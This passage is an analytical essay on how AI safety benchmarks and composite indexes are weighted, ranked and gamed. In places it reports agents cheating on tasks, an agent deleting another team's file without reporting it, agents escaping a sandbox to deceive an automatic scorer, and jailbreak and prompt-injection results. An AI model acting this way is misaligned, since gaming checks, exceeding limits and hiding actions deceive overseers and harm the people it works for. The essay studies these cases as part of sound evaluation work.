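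A benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a way of grading the answers, and the grading can matter more. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every set of prompts from five benchmarks with every grading method, for 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models and had all five graders score the same answers. A model's share of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across graders and 9.9 across sets of prompts. The comparison is only suggestive, because the grader mattered more for just eight of the 13 models.

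Graders can give very different results for the same answers. The ForbiddenQuestions grader counts almost any answer as unsafe, and it failed 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts. The JailbreakBench grader, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details, failed about 12% of the same answers. A pass mark chosen for one grader would therefore be meaningless with the other.

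If graders differed only in severity, rankings would not change. The rankings of the safest and least safe models hardly changed. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models whose makers had deliberately removed their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. But a model adapted for finance moved across nine places depending on the combination of prompts and grader.

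The choice of prompts can also change how well-known models rank. Kaiyom and colleagues added strings of text designed to defeat safety training to HarmBench prompts and retested nine models. Scores fell by 25.9% on average. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth, while GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second.

Separate indexes for each kind of harm may solve this problem for fraud, as sub-indexes did for farm products, but they look less promising for privacy. The benchmarks' rankings of the 13 models had an average correlation of 0.84 on fraud and 0.29 on privacy. Within a single benchmark, however, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms, so a model's privacy rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute such disagreements to borderline answers. For example, some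 graders count an explanation of how data breaches work as harmful, while others count it as information.

### From released models to a developer's choices

If a set of tests had one strong common factor, the index would summarize released models well. It could still mislead a developer who trained a model to raise its score on the index.

Four invented developers have the following scores on tests of jailbreak resistance and privacy.

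| Developer | Jailbreak resistance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 59 |
| B | 69 | 71 |
| C | 81 | 79 |
| D | 89 | 91 |

The jailbreak and privacy scores have a correlation of 0.99 only because the developers differ greatly in how much they spend on safety and very little in how they divide that spending. A regulator who saw this correlation might reasonably drop the privacy test to save money. If developer C then moved staff from privacy to jailbreaks, raising its jailbreak score 10 points to 91 and lowering its privacy score 10 points to 69, the regulator would wrongly predict a privacy score of about 92.

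The general reason is that a common factor restricts where released models lie, but not where training can take a model. If all models lie on the line $x_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i f$, where $\mu_i$ is the average score on test $i$, then any weights with $\sum_i w_i\lambda_i > 0$ rank them by $f$. If the decision-maker's objective $U$ also rises with $f$, the ranking is right whatever the exact weights. Training can change the scores by small amounts $dx_i$ in other directions. The index then changes by $\sum_i w_i\,dx_i$ and the objective by

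$$\sum_i \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i.$$

These two sums are certain to have the same sign only if the weights are proportional to the values $\partial U/\partial x_i$. With any other weights, some small change in the scores raises the index and makes the decision-maker worse off. Whether training can produce that change depends on the technology, and we can't determine it from correlations between released models. Lewbel's independence condition guards against a similar error, in which an analyst mistakes a pattern in past purchases for the effect of a larger budget.

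Correlations can also make a trade-off look unavoidable when it isn't. Stricter models tend to refuse more harmless requests, but the newest version of Anthropic's classifiers reduced both unwanted refusals and high-risk vulnerabilities compared with the previous generation. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the same privacy defense increased safety risk on one model and lowered it on another. Stanford HAI also mentions safety gains that reduced accuracy.

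Comparisons within models can give a different answer from comparisons between them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). Removing each model's average and each language's average brought the correlation to −0.03, so a model was no safer in the languages where its knowledge was unexpectedly good. This was not an experiment, but it suggests that improving a model's general knowledge in one language might do little for its safety there.

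Statistical analysis should therefore not set the weights of an index that developers will train towards. Some economic indexes have taken their weights from principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the combination of scores with the greatest variance. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights are unrelated to what the index is supposed to value, and note that simpler weights replaced them in an index of product market regulation. OR-Bench-Hard has a negative loading on the strictness factor, so a developer would score higher on a safety index with weights proportional to the loadings by making its model refuse harmless requests.

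### When the order is good enough

A defender of composite indexes can accept all this and reply that many users only want to know which released models are safer overall, and the evidence supports that reply when the differences are large. In the HELM Safety scores above, GPT-5 does at least as well as Grok-4 on all five benchmarks, and better on four. Any set of positive weights would therefore rank GPT-5 higher, however many traits the tests measure. GPT-5 leads Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek R1 in the same way. The stable extremes in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings suggest that large differences often remain when the grader changes.

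Closer comparisons depend more on the weights. GPT-5 averages 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 0.97, but Claude does better on BBQ, which tests social bias. With equal weights on the other four tests, Claude would come first if BBQ counted more than four times as much as each of them. That would be an unusual weighting, though a company that screens job applications might choose it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are closer still, at 0.914 and 0.906, but reversing their order takes about as large a change in the weights. Gemini leads by a combined 0.05 on BBQ and XSTest, and Llama would come first if those two tests had less than about a fifth of their present weight. A slightly stricter grader could also put Llama first by failing five more of Gemini's 100 answers on SimpleSafetyTests.

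## Which decisions can rest on one number

Llama 4 Maverick would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro in HELM Safety if two of the five tests counted for much less, so whoever sets the weights also settles which of the two ranks higher. Designers usually choose weights to express importance. One who gives jailbreak resistance 40% and truthfulness 20% probably means that jailbreaks matter twice as much. In a weighted sum, however, weights work only as exchange rates. If the index is $I = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then

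$$\frac{\partial I/\partial x_j}{\partial I/\partial x_k} = \frac{w_j}{w_k},$$

so a model that loses one point of jailbreak resistance gets its old total back by gaining two points of truthfulness. The designer might reject that exchange, because no amount of truthfulness makes up for helping someone build a bomb.

The exchange rate also depends on the units. Designers often rescale each test so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. Suppose jailbreak scores run from 60 to 100 and truthfulness scores from 90 to 100. One original point becomes 2.5 points on jailbreaks and 10 on truthfulness, so with equal weights a point of truthfulness offsets four points of jailbreak resistance. Adding a model that scores 80 on jailbreaks and 50 on truthfulness reduces a point of truthfulness to 2 rescaled points, which offset 0.8 original points of jailbreak resistance. Two of the older models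 may then swap ranks, even though the weights are still equal.

Economists argued about such trade-offs after the United Nations redesigned its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. A defender of the new version called the trade-offs irrelevant to the index. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), published by New York University's Development Research Institute, the economist Martin Ravallion replied that the same defender had faulted the old version for assuming constant trade-offs. He added that the trade-off in any composite index is the ratio of the marginal weights.

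The old index was an average of three components, and the new one is the cube root of their product. As Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, points out, this greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and most users will not realize it. The reason is that in a product, the effect of one component depends on the others. If $L$, $S$ and $Y$ are the scores for longevity, schooling and income, then

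$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L}(LSY)^{1/3} = \frac{(LSY)^{1/3}}{3L}.$$

For a rich country with 0.9 on all three components, the weight on longevity is 0.33, as in the old average. For a poor country with 0.6 for longevity and 0.3 for each of the others, it is 0.21. If a safety evaluator switched from an average to a product so that one bad score would hurt more, better jailbreak resistance would likewise count for less in a model that was weak elsewhere.

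Ravallion's objection to another index, the UN's Multidimensional Poverty Index, is related to Hicks's theorem. In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, he compares the index to adding up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. An economist who adds up a household's consumption can use market prices as weights, and theory justifies this under certain conditions, but no such theory covers the poverty index. Safety scores have the same problem. Nobody buys them, so they have no market prices and someone has to choose the weights. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, by Decancq and Lugo, argues that designers should state the weights openly, set them with the implied trade-offs in mind, and respect the preferences of the people concerned.

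Composite indexes survive this criticism because people need summaries. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote an OECD handbook on building better indexes for ranking countries in areas such as innovation and sustainable development. A minister who will not read forty tables may read one ranking and ask why her country does badly. The Future of Life Institute defends its index in similar terms, as a way to make scattered commitments and claims comparable for specialists and the general public. That is a real benefit. The exact exchange rates hardly matter to a reader who only wants to know where to look next, but they do matter once someone acts on the total.

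### Three ways to report safety

In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, and each could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. Its scale counts B as 3.0, B- as 2.7, C+ as 2.3, C as 2.0, C- as 1.7, D+ as 1.3, D as 1.0, D- as 0.7 and F as 0.

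| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | D- | C- | C- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C- | D- | D- |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | D+ | F | D- |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | D+ | D | D |
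| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Alibaba Cloud has the same grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, yet its overall score is 0.01 lower. Whatever positive weights the index uses, this can happen only because each letter covers a range of scores. The institute seems to round down, since it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ and xAI's 0.65 an F, although these scores are closer to a B- and a D-. If so, an F can mean anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Given their letters, Z.ai's overall score could be anywhere between 0.57 and 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's between 0.68 and 1.12.

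Suppose Alibaba Cloud scored 0.70 in governance and Z.ai scored 0.60. Z.ai would need a combined lead of only about 0.16 in the other five domains to finish 0.01 ahead. Averaging several reviewers' letter grades normally produces fractions of this size, so rounding is enough to explain the anomaly. Readers cannot confirm this because the scorecard shows no decimals for the domains and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

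Reviewers who choose the weights themselves can account for interactions between indicators. For example, they can discount a good whistleblowing policy at a company that punishes whistleblowers. But nobody can then state the exchange rate between two indicators. Between domains the rate is one to one, so a full grade gained on information sharing makes up for a full grade lost on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Few people who worry about such systems would accept that exchange.

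With fixed equal weights, anyone can work out the exchange rates between components. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) uses equal weights in a preliminary ranking of 17 models. It names four criteria (human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and avoiding socially harmful actions) but shows three component scores per model, and every total equals their average. Three models tie at 73. Gemini 2.5 Flash has component scores of 55, 95 and 68, DeepSeek V3.2 has 55, 96 and 68, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 51, 96 and 71. DeepSeek V3.2 scores at least as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash on every component but ranks one place below it, perhaps because of rounding here too.

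Equal weights also let very good scores offset a terrible one. EuroSafeAI gives a B, meaning "Good", for a total between 65 and 79. A model with perfect scores on two components and a zero on the third would average 67 and get a B.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into an overall score. But each benchmark result is still a composite. The result for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on a task instead of doing it properly, averaged over 25 scenarios. A rate of 4% could come from an agent that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24.

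That difference matters to a company whose work resembles the one bad scenario. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A software company with shared storage should care more about that scenario than about the average, and it can look up the details because Gray Swan publishes results for each environment.

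### Rankings that survive a change of weights

People don't need to agree on the weights to rank two options when one is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one, as with GPT-5 and Grok-4 in HELM Safety. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better grade than each of the other six companies in all six domains. This settles 18 of the 36 comparisons between pairs of companies and identifies the top three.

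When options A and B each lead on something, users can still agree on a range of reasonable weights. Suppose they think each weight could be anywhere from half to twice its stated value. The worst case for A then halves the weights of the tests where A leads and doubles those where B leads. If $P$ is the sum of A's weighted leads and $N$ the sum of B's, A stays ahead under every permitted set of weights if

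$$\tfrac{1}{2}P > 2N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P > 4N.$$

Anthropic passes this test against OpenAI. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, and its lead there, $N$, is less than 0.4 because both companies have a C+. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 amounts to about 2.3 points over the six domains, so $P$ is about $N + 2.3$, which exceeds $4N$ whenever $N$ is below about 0.77. OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment counted more than six times as much as each of the other domains.

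Meta's fourth place is less secure. Z.ai beats Meta by between 0.7 and 1.3 points on current harms, which mostly covers how products behave rather than what companies promise. Z.ai would overtake Meta if that domain counted three to five times as much as each of the others (the exact multiple depends on the missing decimals). A hospital that only wants a well-behaved model might reasonably use such weights, or ignore the other five domains altogether, but an investor worried about how Meta makes decisions would not.

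Claude Sonnet 4.6's first place in EuroSafeAI's ranking is secure. It scores 74, 100 and 68, and is at least as good as 15 of the other 16 models on every component. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the remaining model, it leads by 23 and 4 points on two components and trails by 3 on the third, so its combined lead of 27 points is more than four times its deficit. The order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 is arbitrary by the same test, because one model's leads total 3 points and the other's total 4.

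A ranking that no change of weights would reverse can still be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra does better than its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on all three of Gray Swan's headline measures. Attackers break Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 2.3% and 3.3% for Sol. Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs and Sol in 1.1%. But Faisal reports that another model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a cheating rate of 4.1% with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If the ranges for Astra and Sol are similarly wide, the 0.3-point gap between their cheating rates is very weak evidence that Astra cheats less.

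Gemini 4 Neon is further behind, with 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%, so its position on these three measures is more convincing. But the ranking reverses on prompt injection through material that an agent reads, where Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, according to Faisal. A company whose agent opens emails from strangers could reasonably prefer one of them.

### Separate minimums for release

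A pass mark on the average is right for a release decision only if strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a government bought AI only from companies with an overall grade of C or better in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would qualify, although none scores above a D+ in existential safety, where reviewers called constructive attempts "entirely inadequate". If the government instead required at least a C- in every domain, no company would qualify. Choosing between these rules means deciding whether good governance and openness can make up for the lack of a credible plan to control very capable systems. No statistical method can decide this, because it is a judgment about values and risk.

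A rule with separate minimums approves a release only if the score meets the minimum, $x_i \geq t_i$, on every test $i$ where the decision-maker does not let high scores on other tests make up for a low one. Some developers' practice already resembles this. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 treats biological threats, cyber threats and AI self-improvement under separate headings. Along with its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards built entirely from defenses that developers already run in production.

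The tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also illustrate why an industry average would be a poor threshold. FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. An attacker who can choose any of the four pays only the lowest price, however well the other models resist.

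Minimums have costs of their own. Suppose a model truly meets ten minimums, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If these errors are independent, the model fails at least one test with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Letting a developer retake a test as often as it likes makes it easier for a bad model to pass. A model with a 20% chance of passing a test that it should fail has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Regulators should therefore reserve minimum scores for the few harms that nothing can compensate for, make those tests long, and fix the number of attempts in advance. An average may be a good way to choose among the models that pass.

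### Spending totals

A budget can use a single total for safeguards if their relative costs are stable, and a developer can check this with two calculations. It first works out what last year's safeguards would cost at this year's prices, then what this year's safeguards would have cost at last year's prices. If all prices changed in the same proportion, both calculations give the same percentage change. (Statisticians call the two results the Laspeyres and Paasche price indexes.)

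Suppose a developer spent €1 million on automated screening and €1 million on human review last year. Screening then became 96.5% cheaper, as the computing for Anthropic's classifiers did, while the price of review stayed the same. Last year's safeguards would now cost €1.035 million instead of €2 million, so by this measure prices fell by 48%. The developer responds by buying ten times as much screening, for €0.35 million, and the same amount of review. This year's safeguards cost €1.35 million and would have cost €11 million at last year's prices, so prices fell by 88% when measured this way.

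Results of 48% and 88% are too far apart for a single price to describe the bundle, so the developer should budget separately for screening and review. If the results differed by only a percentage point or two, one total would be good enough for planning. One total is more likely to be good enough for plans covering a few months, with salaries and computing contracts already fixed, than for comparisons over several years.

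### Comparisons over time

Between its last two editions, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators and added two, both in the current harms domain. One concerns how companies respond to serious safety incidents, and the other concerns military use. It also added a reviewer to the panel. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, with a score just 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. (One passage of the text still gives it a C+.)

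A score about 0.12 higher in current harms would have kept OpenAI at C+. When grading that domain, reviewers pointed to lawsuits that link the company's products to self-harm and wrongful death, so the new indicator on incidents may account for the whole drop in its grade. OpenAI may also have become less safe, since the institute reports that the company weakened its commitments to pause development. The published grades are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

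An easy remedy would be to ask reviewers for two grades in any domain whose indicators have changed, one based on the old indicators to continue the old series and one based on all the indicators to start a new series. The same method works when an evaluator replaces the language model that grades the answers, as long as both models grade the same set of answers once.

An index with fixed components gradually becomes less relevant, though. Few people would want a 2026 index of AI harms to leave out wrongful deaths because an earlier edition did. An evaluator who wants both an up-to-date index and a reliable trend has to publish two numbers.

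### When developers aim at the index

Let $c_i$ be the cost of raising the score on test $i$ by one point. A developer that wants the highest index for its money starts with the tests where $w_i/c_i$ is largest. If $v_i$ is the harm that one more point prevents, the public would want the developer to start where $v_i/c_i$ is largest. The two rankings can differ a great deal, as in this invented example with equal weights.

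| Test | Points still to gain | Cost per point | Harm prevented per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8 | €10,000 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 30 | €50,000 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions to agents | 40 | €100,000 | 20 |

With €1 million, a developer that aims to raise the index gains all 8 available points on plain requests and spends the rest on 18.4 points of jailbreak resistance. This raises the index by 8.8 points and prevents 100 units of harm. If the developer spent the full €1 million on resistance to hidden instructions, it would gain 10 points there, which would raise the index by only 3.3 points but prevent 200 units of harm.

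Weights of 1, 5 and 20 would remove the conflict in this example because they match the harm prevented per point. But the harm prevented per point changes as attackers change their methods and as easy improvements run out. The evaluator would therefore have to revise the weights regularly, which an index for tracking progress must avoid.

The Future of Life Institute openly tells companies how to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its suggestions range from publishing a whistleblowing policy, which takes little effort, to building a substantial safety team at xAI, which takes much more. Signing a voluntary commitment takes even less effort than publishing a policy, and four companies with no published safety framework gained some credit for signing, although one reviewer called these commitments "generic". One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether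 a company answered the institute's own survey.

Points that are easy to earn can still reflect useful measures. A published whistleblowing policy gives employees something to appeal to, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. But reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud fell short of their policies. To reduce this problem, the Future of Life Institute scores companies' records separately, so a company cannot earn full marks with a document alone.

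A developer can also raise a score without changing the behaviour behind it. If test questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data. Reynolds cites research that replaced public benchmark questions with new ones and found that the public scores had overstated performance. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, so outsiders cannot inspect them and have to trust the company. It pays for its public tests itself but, as Faisal notes, also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

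AI agents can cheat on a benchmark without their developer intending it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A safety index that relies on automatic scoring may need people to check a sample of the highest scores.

### A procedure, and what it costs

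An evaluator or buyer should first write down the decision and the objective, because evidence that supports one use may not support another. Reynolds, for example, presents a benchmark for diagnosing particular failures and warns against using its results to certify a model, rank vendors or produce a universal safety score.

Suppose a health service is choosing an AI assistant for its patients. It wants few harmful answers and many useful ones, and it will not accept a score below 95 on protecting patient data. Three vendors offer models with these hypothetical scores.

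| Test | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in one message resisted | 96 | 92 | 98 |
| Attacks in long conversations resisted | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| Patient data protected | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| Harmless questions answered | 90 | 84 | 95 |
| Plain average | 90.75 | 90.5 | 92.75 |

Vendor C has the best average but fails the minimum on patient data, so the health service rejects it.

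The next step is to group measures whose trade-off rates are stable. If 80% of attacks always came in a single message and 20% in long conversations, and both kinds did equal harm, the health service could combine the first two rows with those weights, giving A 92.8 and B 91.6. But attackers who learn which kind works better will change that split, so it is safer to keep the two rows separate.

The health service should then test pairs of safeguards for interactions. Suppose vendor A offers two optional safeguards. Its model resists 80% of attacks in long conversations with neither, 88% with the first, 87% with the second and 89% with both. The interaction is

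$$89 - 88 - 87 + 80 = -6.$$

A would still be slightly behind B, which resists 90%. Adding the separate gains of 8 and 7 points would give 95% for A and wrongly put it ahead. A developer with ten safeguards needs 56 configurations to test every safeguard and every pair, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. Tests of pairs can miss an effect that appears only when three safeguards run together, and if the order matters, the 45 pairs become 90.

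The next step is to check the weights. Without the optional safeguards, and with both vendors above the privacy minimum, A leads by 4 points on single messages and 6 on harmless questions, while B leads by 10 on long conversations. Neither vendor's combined lead is close to four times the other's, so a modest change in the weights can put either one first. The health service should therefore choose based on how much it worries about persistent attackers, rather than on the average.

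Finally, the index's publisher should release the unrounded components and the number of tests behind each. If the Future of Life Institute gave each domain score to two decimals, readers could try their own weights and check the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Most of this takes little work. The evaluator already has the components and can try different weights in a spreadsheet in a few minutes. Tests for interactions are expensive, and often only the developer can run them. Let $K$ be the cost of the extra work, $p$ the chance that the index would lead to a worse choice, and $L$ the average loss when it does. The work is worthwhile if it would prevent the mistake and $pL > K$. A small firm with a 30% chance of losing €2,000 by picking the worse of two office assistants should not spend more than €600 on the extra work. A health service with millions of patients could justify spending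 far more.

Without a simple number, most of the public would have no information. Hardly anyone will compare Gray Swan's 78 model reports or read the evidence behind 37 indicators, but a reader with two minutes learns something true and useful from Anthropic's score of 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33. The institute could report a tie when scores are as close as 0.88 and 0.87.
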